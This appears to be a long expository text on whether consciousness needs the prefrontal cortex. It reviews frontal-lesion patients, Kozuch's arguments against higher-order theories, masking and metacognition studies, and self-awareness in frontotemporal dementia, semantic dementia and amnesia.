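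KM did well at repeating digits backwards and sorting things into categories, both of which psychologists associate with the frontal lobes. His temper also improved. He later joined the army, served until he had a seizure after heavy exertion, and then found work easily. Six years after the operation, he was one of the more popular people in his village. He was obviously conscious, but he passed the executive tests he took, so his case is not evidence that a person can be conscious without executive function.

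The man with the iron spike is a better case for that purpose. Mataró and colleagues (2001), in *Long-term effects of bilateral frontal brain lesion*, examined him at 81, about 60 years after the spike passed through his head and damaged the underside and outer surface of both frontal lobes. He was cheerful and depended heavily on other people. He had trouble planning, setting realistic goals, and starting or finishing things. His general intellectual abilities were intact, but tests showed deficits in executive function, memory, and drawing or assembling shapes.

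Despite this, he had married, raised two children and kept a stable working life. Boly and colleagues add that he never complained of perceptual or other deficits. That is weaker evidence that he was conscious than it sounds, because Mataró and colleagues found deficits when they tested him. His long family and working life is much better evidence.

*Massive impairment in executive functions with partial preservation of other cognitive functions* (Markowitsch and Kessler, 2000) describes a 27-year-old woman whose frontal lobes were degenerating for reasons her doctors never discovered. Her first scan showed damage to parts of the underside, inner surface and outer surface of both frontal lobes, with more on the right. Fifteen months later, both lobes had shrunk massively and the damage had spread to areas further back.

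She scored very poorly on various tests sensitive to frontal damage, but her short-term memory was normal and her long-term memory for words was superior. Boly and colleagues report that her consciousness and perception were preserved, and it is hard to see how she could otherwise have taken such a range of memory tests and done so well on some. Of the four, her case is the clearest evidence that someone can fail executive tests badly and still be conscious.

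### How much prefrontal cortex was left?

These four cases do not clearly show that people can be conscious without a prefrontal cortex, though they are often cited as evidence for it. The prefrontal cortex would have to be gone, or at least to have stopped working, on both sides, and none of the cases clearly meets this condition.

Boly and colleagues describe Patient A's operation as a complete removal of the prefrontal lobes, but Brickner (1936) called it a "partial bilateral frontal lobectomy" in the subtitle of *The intellectual functions of the frontal lobes*. Both descriptions could be correct, because the frontal lobes include areas for movement and speech that are not prefrontal, and a surgeon could spare those and still remove all the rest. The more serious objection is that defenders of prefrontal theories found large parts of the right prefrontal cortex still present in the published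 pictures of his brain.

Penfield estimated that he removed a third of each of KM's frontal lobes. The proportion of prefrontal cortex he removed must have been larger if he took little from the areas for movement and speech, but it was probably well short of all of it. Much of the tissue he removed had been damaged for 11 years and may have been doing more harm than good. Loring and Meador point out that tissue that causes seizures can disrupt healthy tissue elsewhere. This could explain why KM was better off after the operation, and it means we can learn little from his recovery about what would happen if a surgeon removed the same amount of healthy brain.

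In the other two cases, it is hard to tell how much working tissue remained. Boly and colleagues list the areas that the iron spike affected, but an area can be affected without being destroyed, and the man's brain had 60 years to adapt. The young woman's frontal lobes had shrunk massively by the second scan, but shrunken tissue may still partly work.

Boly and colleagues also mention psychiatric patients from the 1940s who stayed fully conscious after surgeons removed parts of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. The surgeons removed different areas from different patients, so together the operations are good evidence that many prefrontal areas are not individually necessary for consciousness. They do not show that a person could lose all of these areas at once and stay conscious, because the areas each patient had left may have been enough to support consciousness.

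The surviving tissue matters less if the question is about executive function itself, which tests measure more directly than scans do. But a grossly deficient score does not mean a complete loss. The young woman understood what the examiners wanted and persisted long enough to finish the tests, which takes some control of thought and action. The cases show that consciousness can survive very large frontal injuries and very poor executive function. They do not show whether it could survive the complete loss of frontal tissue or executive function.

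People with greater damage might help answer that question, but they rarely appear in published studies. Some neurologists report that patients who have lost nearly all of the outer prefrontal cortex on both sides often seem disconnected from their surroundings and unaware of them. Such patients usually can't take formal tests, so the published cases are weighted towards people who function unusually well after frontal damage.

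### Akinetic mutism

Later reports from people with akinetic mutism suggest that patients who seem disconnected may still be having experiences. If those reports are right, these patients did not speak, move or show feeling because they lacked the will to respond, even though they were aware of what was going on.

Akinetic mutism is the extreme form of the syndrome that follows damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, particularly the anterior cingulate cortex. Loring and Meador describe less severe cases, in which patients never start a conversation and answer questions in single syllables, if at all. They move little, show little or no emotion, and eat and drink only if someone feeds them. Yet some can do adequately on many neuropsychological tests if they cooperate. These patients evidently understand much more than their behaviour suggests, which makes it more plausible that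 people with akinetic mutism do too.

Boly and colleagues cite only one paper, from 1983, for the later reports. Patients who recover may also have had less damage than those who don't, and a patient could assume afterwards that she must have been aware. Researchers could check this by asking her what happened while she was mute. If she remembered a bedside conversation that nobody had since mentioned to her, she was almost certainly conscious at the time. If she remembered nothing, she might still have been conscious and forgotten it.

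Evidence from the time of the illness would be better, but the usual methods are poorly suited to patients who lack motivation. Doctors sometimes look for hidden awareness by asking an unresponsive patient to follow a command while they record the brain's electrical activity. A patient with no will to move her hand may have no will to imagine moving it either, so she could fail this test while hearing and understanding every word. Boly and colleagues describe another method, in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is. The patient doesn't have to do anything, so a lack of motivation should not affect the result in the same way.

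## Frontal damage as a test of workspace and higher-order theories

Large frontal injuries rarely seem to change how the world looks to people. This is a problem for higher-order theories because many of their supporters think the prefrontal cortex produces the higher-order states that make experiences conscious. It is a smaller problem for global workspace theory.

### The argument from frontal damage

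The philosopher Benjamin Kozuch has worked out this objection in a series of articles. Kozuch (2013), in *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness*, directs it at higher-order theories and considers only vision. The argument has five steps:

1. If a higher-order theory is true, some area or network in the brain produces the higher-order states, and nobody can have a conscious experience without it.
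2. This area or network probably includes part of the prefrontal cortex.
3. So prefrontal damage should, at least in some patients, cause striking losses of visual experience.
4. It does not.
5. So either higher-order theories are false, or the higher-order states come from somewhere else.

Much of the evidence for the fourth step is old. Kozuch describes a 1949 study in which Heath and colleagues tested whether frontal operations damage sight, as an experiment on a monkey had suggested. They examined 23 psychiatric patients before and after surgeons removed parts of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. The patients read eye charts and, in a candle-lit room, looked for small white objects against a black screen. None lost any part of the visual field, sharpness of vision or colour vision, and none said that things looked different. In three patients, the surgeons had removed the dorsolateral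 prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer surface, where many higher-order theorists expect to find higher-order states.

*A Legion of Lesions* (Kozuch, 2023) adds a much larger survey from 1923, in which Feuchtwanger reviewed 200 patients with prefrontal damage and found problems with perception in only two. An eye chart and a black screen would reveal a blind patch or a serious loss of sharpness, but would be much less likely to reveal that faint or very brief things had become slightly harder to see.

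### Where the higher-order states might be

Higher-order theorists look for higher-order states in the prefrontal cortex mainly because these states seem sophisticated. On David Rosenthal's theory, a woman who consciously sees red also has a thought that she is seeing red. To have this thought, she must represent herself and a mental state, and represent that state as her own. The prefrontal cortex is a plausible location for such thoughts because it is important for monitoring, working memory and judging one's own performance.

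This evidence is reasonable but indirect. The monitoring that psychologists test is usually deliberate, as when someone checks a sum, whereas Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts are automatic and mostly unconscious. Different parts of the brain might produce the two. Rocco Gennaro, another higher-order theorist, has suggested that people need the prefrontal cortex only for thoughts about their higher-order states, such as noticing that they are aware of seeing red.

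Kozuch identified three other areas that might produce higher-order thoughts: the posterior cingulate cortex, the insula, and the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Damage to them can affect memory, attention, hearing, pain or the understanding of other people's beliefs, but Kozuch found no reports of the expected visual losses. Each area belongs to a network that includes part of the prefrontal cortex. Kozuch considered only areas that seemed likely to produce such complex thoughts, so the search does not rule out the rest of the brain. The findings also matter less for theories that require only simpler higher-order states. For example, a state that merely marks a visual signal as reliable would not require a concept of oneself, and sensory areas might be able to produce it.

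### What a patient should lose

Higher-order theorists and their critics sometimes cite the same experiments for opposite conclusions because they disagree about what effect frontal damage should have. In *Underwhelming force*, Kozuch (2021) tries to work out what the effect should be. If a woman looking at a red patch loses the higher-order state that makes its redness conscious, she should stop experiencing any colour there, rather than see the patch as green. Visual experience contains a vast number of such details, so if damage removed even one higher-order state in ten, she would stop experiencing a great many of them.

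The gaps would probably also move. Unlike many cells in visual areas, most prefrontal cells do not form a map of the visual field, and a single prefrontal cell can take part in different representations at different times. At one moment the centre of the woman's view might lose its colour, and at the next a passing car might look like a series of still pictures. No patient in the studies Kozuch reviews describes anything like this.

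However, the prediction assumes that losing a tenth of the system deletes about a tenth of the higher-order states. If many cells contribute to each representation, losing some of them might instead weaken every representation slightly. Hakwan Lau and Richard Brown have proposed a version of higher-order theory in which the higher-order state determines only how intense an experience is. Partial damage might then make everything look slightly fainter. Kozuch thinks patients would find such fading just as remarkable as gaps. That is plausible if the world suddenly looked as faint as a memory, but a slight fading would be easy to miss, particularly for someone recovering from brain surgery.

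It is also unclear whether doctors would discover the loss. They usually ask patients to describe their problems, then to read, copy drawings and name colours. A higher-order theorist could object that a patient might read an eye chart without consciously seeing the letters, much as people with blindsight can locate things they say they can't see. Kozuch replies that patients would be astonished to find themselves reading letters they couldn't consciously see, and would say so. A theorist could also object that patients who cannot form higher-order states might be unable to notice what they have lost. Kozuch answers that damage rarely destroys an ability completely, so most patients should still be able to notice large and lasting gaps. Both replies are convincing if the loss is dramatic, but they give little reason to think that anyone would notice a small one.

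### Seeing a digit before it disappears

Two experiments with more sensitive tests both found an effect of prefrontal damage. Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness*, studied visual masking in patients with damage limited to part of the prefrontal cortex. When a digit flashes on a screen and other shapes quickly follow it, people see only the shapes, but after a longer delay they see the digit too. Healthy people need an interval of about 50 milliseconds to see the digit, according to Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*.

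The patients needed a longer interval, by an average of about 20 milliseconds according to Kozuch. The difference remained even when cues directed attention to the right time or place, so poor attention is not an obvious explanation. It was greatest in patients with damage to the front of the left prefrontal cortex. Patients' reports of what they saw were affected more than their accuracy, which was essentially normal when they reported seeing the digit.

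Workspace theorists can count this result as a success. They think the prefrontal cortex helps amplify a weak signal until it becomes conscious, so a person with damage there should need a stronger signal or more time. Boly and colleagues instead conclude that the prefrontal cortex influences the process that produces the experience but is not part of it, because the patients still saw the digit when the interval was a little longer. Kozuch points out that the patients still saw the background and the shapes that followed, so they lost at most the form and identity of one digit in one place.

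The patients may also have become more cautious about saying that they saw the digit, like Ben in the invented example of the faint light. This would affect their reports more than their accuracy, but it would not explain the effect on accuracy, which seems to have been smaller but real. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the prefrontal cortex affects whether people see something that is barely visible. It is much weaker evidence on whether they need the prefrontal cortex to see something clearly visible, such as a bus.

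### Judging one's own accuracy

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested how well people could judge whether they were right. Seven participants had damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, eleven had damage to a temporal lobe, and 19 were healthy. All the damage came from surgery for tumours or epilepsy at least six months earlier.

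On each of 200 trials, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds. They chose the circle with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. One circle always had 50 dots, and the computer adjusted the number in the other so that the task was about equally hard for everyone. In a separate test, participants studied lists of 50 words. They then saw pairs of words, chose the word in each pair that had been on the list, and again rated their confidence.

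To measure self-judgement separately from task performance and general confidence, the researchers used the ratio meta-d′/d′. A person's d′ is their sensitivity in the task, and their meta-d′ is the sensitivity expected from how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose Carla's d′ is 1, but her confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal judge with a d′ of 0.5. Her ratio is 0.5, so her confidence reflects only part of the information she used to choose.

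| Average for each group | Prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about dots | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Difference between the circles, in dots | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Confidence about dots (1 to 6) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Meta-d′/d′ for dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Meta-d′/d′ for words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal damage compared the dots as accurately as anyone else, but their confidence was a much poorer guide to when they were right. Their confidence about remembered words was as informative as other people's, so they could use the scale. But there were only seven patients, and their damage was mostly on the right, so the difference between vision and memory may not hold for the prefrontal cortex in general. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and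 Buckley, 2019) found that monkeys do need one part of it to judge their own memories.

Defenders of prefrontal theories especially value results in which prefrontal damage affects people's judgements about what they see but not their accuracy. They would expect roughly this pattern if the prefrontal cortex made seeing conscious, since accuracy alone is a poor measure of experience, as blindsight suggests. They add that it is unclear whether someone could consciously see a thing with no sense at all that it was there.

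However, the dots were bright white on a black screen and stayed visible for most of a second, so the participants were unsure only about which circle had more. A person can see both circles clearly and still not know how far to trust her guess. The experiment shows that prefrontal damage can impair metacognition about a visual judgement, but it gives little reason to think that the circles looked any different to these patients. It supports higher-order theories only if the process that makes seeing conscious also produces this kind of confidence, which the theories' critics would deny.

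Some higher-order theorists also appeal to neglect, in which people fail to notice things on one side, usually the left. For example, a man with neglect may shave only half of his face. Neglect usually follows damage to the parietal lobe, but sometimes follows frontal damage. Kozuch regards it as the most promising lesion evidence for higher-order theories, but thinks it is probably a disorder of attention. If the damaged area made one side of the visual field conscious, damage to the same area in both hemispheres should make people unaware of both sides, and it apparently does not.

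### Part of experience or only an influence on it?

The case for treating the prefrontal cortex as a background condition rests both on the weak effects of damaging it and on how these differ from the effects of damage further back in the brain. Boly and colleagues make this comparison. Depending on its location, damage further back can leave people unable to see colours, recognise faces or perceive more than one object at a time. There is little evidence of such specific losses after frontal damage.

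Boly and colleagues also discuss people in a vegetative state after a head injury. Among those still in this state a year later, 98% have damage to the back of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. About half of patients have frontal damage early on, but it does not predict who will recover. These findings fit the view that consciousness depends more on the back of the cortex than on the front. However, damage to the corpus callosum may partly be a sign that the injury was severe throughout the brain.

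Electrical stimulation shows a similar difference. When surgeons stimulate the visual areas of an awake patient, the patient may see flashes of light, and stimulating an area on the underside of the right hemisphere can disrupt face perception. Stimulating most of the frontal cortex does not change experience in such specific ways. However, stimulating the cingulate cortex has given patients intrusive thoughts or a determination to persevere, and stimulation further out on the frontal lobes has occasionally caused complex hallucinations. The usual lack of effect is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a current that activates neighbouring prefrontal cells together may not produce any recognisable experience if those cells represent unrelated things.

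Brain recordings are harder to interpret. In many experiments, the prefrontal cortex is more active when people report seeing something than when they miss it. Boly and colleagues think this activity has more to do with the task than with seeing, because it tends to disappear when people see things they don't have to report. They cite recordings from electrodes on the surface of patients' brains, in which visual areas responded quickly to pictures but the frontal response depended on the task. Defenders of prefrontal theories cite the same study, because a small frontal response remained when patients did not have to respond. Rafael Malach, whose laboratory made the recordings, criticizes these theories and holds the localist view that activity within sensory areas can be enough for experience.

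In a comparison of workspace theory and integrated information theory published in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium also looked for the contents of experience in prefrontal activity. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. From prefrontal activity, the researchers could tell what kind of thing a person was looking at, but not which way it was facing, even though the person could see this clearly. Workspace theorists had also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared, which the researchers mostly did not find. They also did not find that areas at the back of the cortex stayed synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, which was one of the main predictions of integrated information theory.

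Decoding what someone is seeing from their brain activity cannot decisively test these theories. People may think about a face even if nobody asks them to, so prefrontal activity that reveals the face may come from the thought and not from the experience of seeing it. A failure to decode something may only mean that the recordings were too coarse. Studies of patients with frontal damage can, at least in principle, show what happens without the prefrontal activity, which decoding cannot.

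### Ways to save the theories

Prefrontal theories may be compatible with the lesion evidence if the workspace is distributed. A workspace that includes parietal as well as prefrontal areas might keep working after losing some of them. The strongest support for this comes from a monkey experiment described by LeDoux and colleagues. Nakamura and Mishkin damaged the frontal and parietal cortex in one hemisphere and stopped visual signals from reaching those regions in the other. The monkeys behaved as if they were blind, although their visual cortex was intact.

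This effect is much larger than a delay of 20 milliseconds. But the researchers disrupted both parietal and frontal areas, so the result supports the importance of the whole network, not of its prefrontal part. We also cannot tell whether the monkeys saw nothing or saw things but could not act on them. Kozuch adds that damage to one part of a network often impairs its function, as happens with attention, so damage to one part of a distributed workspace should still have clear effects. Workspace theorists can keep their theory testable by predicting that combined frontal and parietal damage will reduce experience far more than either does alone. If they say only that enough of the network must have survived in any conscious patient, no patient could be evidence against their theory.

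Another suggestion is that the prefrontal cortex contains only *pointers* to what people perceive, much as a library catalogue card gives a book's location but not its text. Prefrontal activity might make a representation of a face in the visual areas conscious by picking it out, without representing the face in any detail. Kozuch discusses similar versions of higher-order theory, in which the higher-order state refers to a sensory state without copying its content.

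If the prefrontal cortex contains only pointers, that would explain why the Cogitate researchers could not tell from its activity which way a face was turned. It would not explain the lesion evidence. If people need the pointer to see the face consciously, a patient who loses it should lose the experience, however little detail the pointer contained. Theorists who dismiss failed decoding because the prefrontal cortex may contain only pointers also cannot treat successful decoding as strong evidence for their theory.

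Defenders also say that the damage is never complete. This is true of the best-known cases, in which some prefrontal tissue probably survived on at least one side. The reply is testable if defenders also predict that people lose more experience as they lose more of the prefrontal cortex. But the patients with the greatest damage are the hardest to assess. Kozuch mentions a patient, described by the neuroscientist Robert Knight at a conference in 2010, who had large prefrontal lesions on both sides and hardly responded to anything. This patient may still have been having experiences, as people with akinetic mutism seem to. One woman who recovered from akinetic mutism said that she had been able to follow conversations but had "nothing to say", and that her mind had been "empty".

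If someone lost consciousness after complete prefrontal damage, that would not prove that the prefrontal cortex produces experience, because this region may also help keep people awake. *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia* reports that animals took longer to wake from an anaesthetic when researchers had inactivated the prefrontal cortex, but not when they had inactivated parietal cortex. Boly and colleagues could therefore accept that massive frontal damage abolishes consciousness and still call the prefrontal cortex a background condition. The opposite result would be much more informative, because if a person with no working prefrontal tissue could describe what she saw, theories on which everyone needs that tissue to be conscious would be false.

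Finally, *other regions may take over*. Voytek and colleagues found that, in people with damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex, the other side became more active on trials they got right. Kozuch objects that, without a healthy comparison group, the study cannot show that this extra activity restored normal performance. Many patients with prefrontal damage also have problems with planning or working memory for years. If the brain cannot restore those abilities, it would be surprising for it to regularly restore the ability to produce higher-order states so well that nobody noticed a difference.

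Damage to one side is nonetheless a weak test. Losing the front of one temporal lobe has much milder effects than semantic dementia, which damages both. Damage to the prefrontal cortex may likewise have milder effects when it is limited to one side. Kozuch describes an experiment in which two monkeys had problems with working memory and detecting objects after researchers damaged one side of the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys recovered within three months. When the researchers then damaged the other side, the problems were worse and were still present six months later.

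If recovery explains the weak effects of old injuries, disrupting the prefrontal cortex for a few minutes should have stronger effects, because other areas would have little time to adapt. Rounis and colleagues did this in 2010 by applying magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of healthy volunteers. As Kozuch reports, the volunteers then rated briefly flashed shapes as less clear, but they did not report large gaps in what they saw. This counts somewhat against the idea that recovery hides a dramatic loss. However, the pulses only weaken activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, so the objection that the disruption was incomplete applies here too.

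Each of these replies is reasonable, and more than one may be correct. But a theorist who can choose among them after seeing each patient can explain almost any result. The replies would be more convincing if the theories' defenders said in advance which injuries should remove which experiences, and how soon after the injury researchers should test for the loss.

### Executive function and the prefrontal cortex are different questions

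The prefrontal cortex may do things that executive tests do not measure. Conscious patients with very poor executive function therefore do not show that consciousness can occur without the prefrontal cortex, although people sometimes argue that they do. The patients studied by Fleming and colleagues may illustrate this. They did not differ significantly from healthy people on tests of working memory and switching, but they were much worse at judging their own accuracy on a task with dots. With so few patients, the standard tests could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result shows how a patient might keep executive function and lose something else that is essential to consciousness according to a prefrontal theory.

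The conclusion about executive function is also more secure, because it does not depend on how much tissue has survived. People can be conscious with very poor executive function, whichever areas are damaged.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that several large parts of the prefrontal cortex are probably not individually necessary for ordinary vision. Theories that require a separate, elaborate higher-order thought for every conscious detail are the hardest to reconcile with how little patients lose. Workspace theory is easier to reconcile with the evidence, because a modest rise in the threshold for seeing a faint digit is close to what it would predict if part of a large network stopped working.

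## Insight, self-monitoring and awareness of oneself

According to higher-order theories, consciousness depends on a kind of self-awareness. Many people with bvFTD are unaware of how much they have changed, yet they still see, hear and feel. Whether this is a problem for the theories depends on which kind of self-awareness these people have lost.

### Four kinds of self-awareness

The most basic kind of self-awareness is the sense that an experience is one's own. A man with a headache knows immediately that the pain is his. People also notice errors as they make them, as when a typist feels her finger land on the wrong key. They know some of their current character traits, such as being shy or quick to anger. People who are ill usually know that they are, although some brain diseases cause anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own illness or deficit.

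Insight and self-monitoring can also differ within a healthy person. For example, someone who wrongly thinks he is a good listener may still notice every typing mistake he makes. The table shows the usual findings in the three conditions, though patients vary considerably.

| | Amnesia | Semantic dementia | bvFTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense that an experience is one's own | No clear sign of loss | No clear sign of loss | No clear sign of loss early on |
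| Noticing errors | Few direct tests | Few direct tests | Often impaired |
| Knowing one's current character | Accurate in several patients | Too favourable about empathy | Often out of date |
| Knowing that one is ill | Many know their memory is poor | Many know they are losing words | Often absent, or present without concern |

### How people with bvFTD rate themselves

Researchers usually measure insight by asking a patient and a close relative the same questions. *Self awareness and personality change in dementia* (Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2005) compared self-ratings and relatives' ratings of personality for 12 people with the frontal form of frontotemporal dementia, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older adults. The relatives rated each person's personality both at the time of the study and before the illness. In the table, a positive number means that people rated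 themselves higher on a trait than their relatives did. Ten points is one standard deviation in the general population.

| Trait | Frontotemporal dementia, compared with relatives' view of them now | Frontotemporal dementia, compared with relatives' view of them before the illness | Alzheimer's disease, now | Healthy, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloof, introverted | −20.7 | +1.3 | −3.1 | +0.9 |
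| Cold-hearted | −15.5 | −4.8 | +0.3 | +4.5 |
| Unassured, submissive | −15.4 | +1.2 | −12.3 | +0.7 |
| Gregarious, extraverted | +18.8 | −2.6 | +8.8 | −0.8 |

People with frontotemporal dementia described their current personalities very inaccurately, but their descriptions fit their former selves rather well. On six of the questionnaire's eight traits, their answers were closer to their relatives' account of the past than of the present, so they were not answering at random. Rankin and colleagues conclude that the patients had failed to update their picture of themselves.

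The patients may also have been flattering themselves. If relatives remember the healthy person fondly, a flattering self-portrait will match those memories whether or not it is out of date. A patient who was arrogant before the illness and became meek would be a better test, because his outdated self-image would be the less flattering one.

People with bvFTD can report much less change in their behaviour than those who know them do. *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* compares ratings of behavioural change by 15 people with bvFTD and by informants who knew them. The median rating for increased apathy was 1 from patients and 38 from informants. For disinhibition the medians were 0 and 19, and for executive problems 8 and 41. In *Neural correlates of behavioural symptoms in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients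 with bvFTD also rated their behaviour as unchanged, whereas people with Alzheimer's disease and their carers agreed that there had been changes, mainly executive problems.

Poor insight distinguishes frontotemporal dementia from Alzheimer's disease mostly at the start of the illness. *Anosognosia in Early- and Late-Onset Dementia and Its Association With Neuropsychiatric Symptoms* reports average scores early in the illness of 5.39 for frontotemporal dementia and 3.16 for Alzheimer's disease in people who fell ill relatively young, on a scale where higher scores mean less awareness. By the time of the study, the difference was no longer significant.

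People with Alzheimer's disease may underestimate their problems because they forget the times when those problems caused trouble. *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?* argues that this explanation works less well for bvFTD, which tends to spare episodic memory. That premise is doubtful, because O'Callaghan and colleagues found memory problems in bvFTD as bad as those in Alzheimer's disease. But even if memory is equally poor in both diseases, forgetting can't explain why people with bvFTD have worse insight.

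### Not knowing and not caring

A man with frontotemporal dementia who has spent his family's savings may deny that he did anything unusual, or he may admit it and show no concern. Mendez and Shapira (2005), in *Loss of Insight and Functional Neuroimaging in Frontotemporal Dementia*, argue that loss of insight in this disease is often of the second kind. They call it anosodiaphoria (indifference to a deficit), as opposed to anosognosia (unawareness of one). Insight was poorest in patients whose brain scans showed the greatest reduction in right frontal lobe activity, though this pattern was not statistically significant.

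One way to tell unawareness from unconcern is to give the patient the facts. After being corrected, people with bvFTD can be as aware of their disorder as people with Alzheimer's disease and still be unconcerned about it. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* similarly describes patients who remain indifferent when doctors confront them with poor test results or with the harm they have done to their families.

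The questionnaires don't separate lack of awareness from lack of concern, because a patient who doesn't care how he has changed may not think hard about the questions. Indifference therefore probably explains some of the gap between patients' and relatives' answers. A patient who knows he is ill but isn't troubled by it has lost an emotion. He still has experiences, though their content differs from a worried patient's.

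El Haj, Kapogiannis and Boutoleau-Bretonnière (2022), in *Who am I?*, asked people to complete sentences beginning "I am". Patients with bvFTD produced fewer sentences than healthy people, but with a similar mixture of physical, social and psychological descriptions. This could mean that their sense of self had weakened, or that they had become worse at producing ideas on any subject, as many people with bvFTD do.

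### Noticing mistakes

In *Loss of insight in frontotemporal dementia, corticobasal degeneration and progressive supranuclear palsy*, O'Keeffe, Murray and colleagues tested whether patients noticed their errors as they happened. The digits 1 to 9 appeared repeatedly in order. Participants clicked for every digit except 3, and said "hit" if they clicked on a 3 by mistake. A second task used the letters X and Y in the same way. The researchers calculated the proportion of mistakes that participants noticed.

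In one study, 14 people with frontotemporal dementia, 11 of whom had the behavioural variant, noticed a smaller proportion of their errors than people with either of two movement disorders. All three groups did worse than healthy people. The three patient groups did not differ in how well they knew their own deficits, which suggests that noticing an error and knowing that one makes errors are at least partly separate abilities. Poor knowledge of deficits was also associated with low empathy and difficulty recognising emotions in faces, but failure to notice errors was not.

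Lapses of attention may explain much of the result. How often patients clicked on the 3 was the only measure that predicted how poorly they noticed their errors. Someone who isn't paying attention to the screen will click when he shouldn't and fail to notice, even if he has no separate problem with monitoring himself. The patients with frontal damage who misjudged their accuracy about dots are clearer evidence of a self-monitoring problem, because they did the task itself as well as anyone.

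### What people with semantic dementia know about their loss

DM, the surgeon who used dictionaries to practise words, plainly knew that he was losing them. But Budson and colleagues observe that patients who have lost a concept completely may assume they have never come across the thing. A patient can therefore know that she is ill yet greatly underestimate how much she has lost.

Some patients are distressed by their illness, and DM's efforts suggest that he minded his. It is less clear how common such distress is. *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* (Sollberger, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) reports that people with semantic dementia averaged 6.1 out of 30 on a depression questionnaire, compared with 2.1 for healthy people. The difference was not significant, and a depression score doesn't show what someone is unhappy about.

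In the same study, 16 people with semantic dementia, 28 with bvFTD and 19 healthy people rated their own concern for others. Informants, usually relatives, gave them average ratings of 20.2, 21.0 and 28.8 respectively. Compared with the informants' ratings, people with semantic dementia rated themselves 7.7 points higher and those with bvFTD 5.8 points higher, while healthy people rated themselves 0.8 points lower. All three groups therefore gave themselves about 27 or 28. The patients seem to have credited themselves with an ordinary level of sympathy that many of them no longer had.

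Rankin and colleagues point out that questionnaires are risky in a disease that destroys knowledge of what words mean. A patient who only vaguely understands "tender" may just choose the answer that sounds nicer. The finding also casts doubt on an earlier, more encouraging result. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which people with semantic dementia rated their own traits much as healthy people did, but no relatives checked the ratings. If the patients' traits had changed, these normal-looking ratings would be a sign of poor insight.

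### Knowing one's character without remembering events

KC's personality changed profoundly after his motorcycle accident. Juskenaite and colleagues report that when he rated his own traits more than ten years later, his answers resembled his mother's ratings of how he was then, not her ratings of how he had been before the accident. His knowledge of his own personality had kept up with the change, although he could not recall a single event since the accident.

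Another such case was WJ, a student whose head injury temporarily removed her memories of the previous six months, including her first semester at university. Five days after the injury, she described what she had been like at university. She gave a similar description three weeks later, when her memories had returned. Her description of herself at university only weakly resembled her description of herself in high school, so she was not simply describing an earlier self that she could still remember.

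DB, who lost his episodic memory after a cardiac arrest, had also lost some of his general knowledge. His ratings of himself agreed with his daughter's ratings of him, but his ratings of her did not agree with her own.

Researchers have explained how these patients know their own traits in several ways. Tulving thought KC had stored his new traits as he might have stored any other fact. That is harder to believe of DB, whose store of facts was damaged. The psychologist Stanley Klein and his team, who tested DB, suggested that knowledge of one's own traits is separate from other knowledge and unusually resistant to brain damage. Juskenaite and colleagues propose that patients may not need stored knowledge at all. For example, a patient asked whether he is independent could imagine facing a difficult problem, notice that he feels inclined to tackle it himself, and answer yes.

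People with amnesia often imagine scenes poorly, but this method needs only a sense of how one would react, not a detailed scene. bvFTD is harder for the proposal to explain. If imagined reactions come from the same source as real ones, a man who has become cold should imagine himself reacting coldly and rate himself as cold. If he doesn't, perhaps he never consults his reactions, or the disease has made him bad at reading them. It would help to test someone very soon after a personality change, before they had time to learn about it, but Juskenaite and colleagues know of no such study.

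### Selves and agents

Carl Craver, the philosopher who studied KC's attitudes to time, argues that people with episodic amnesia remain selves and agents. He opposes the view that a person who can't relive the past or picture the future has no real self, or at best a badly damaged one. People who hold this view usually care about selves because selves know who they are, have lasting preferences, and can give up something now for the sake of later. All of this was true of KC. He knew his own character, and he would wait for a larger sum of money about as patiently as other people.

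The argument is persuasive about those abilities, but it does not rule out other losses. KC could not think of anything he regretted, and a person who forgets a promise within minutes can keep it only if somebody reminds him. The argument would also fail to persuade someone who accepts John Locke's view that a person is the same self only as far back as memory reaches, because on that view sensible choices cannot make up for missing memories. But this view oddly implies that KC was not the man whose traits he described accurately.

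### Patient R

Several theories tie self-awareness to particular parts of the brain. A. D. Craig, for example, has proposed that the insula produces the "sentient self". *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) tested such theories with Patient R, a 57-year-old man who had contracted herpes encephalitis in 1980. He had lost about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, along with all of the right medial prefrontal cortex and much of the left. The disease had also damaged both hippocampi, leaving him severely amnesic.

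The researchers secretly put black make-up on R's nose while he was doing another task. Fifteen minutes later he sat down at a mirror, wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there. On two consecutive days, he correctly said whether he appeared in each of 32 photographs. When the researchers cropped the pictures to show only faces, he recognised himself in 8 of 16, but he never mistook anyone else for himself.

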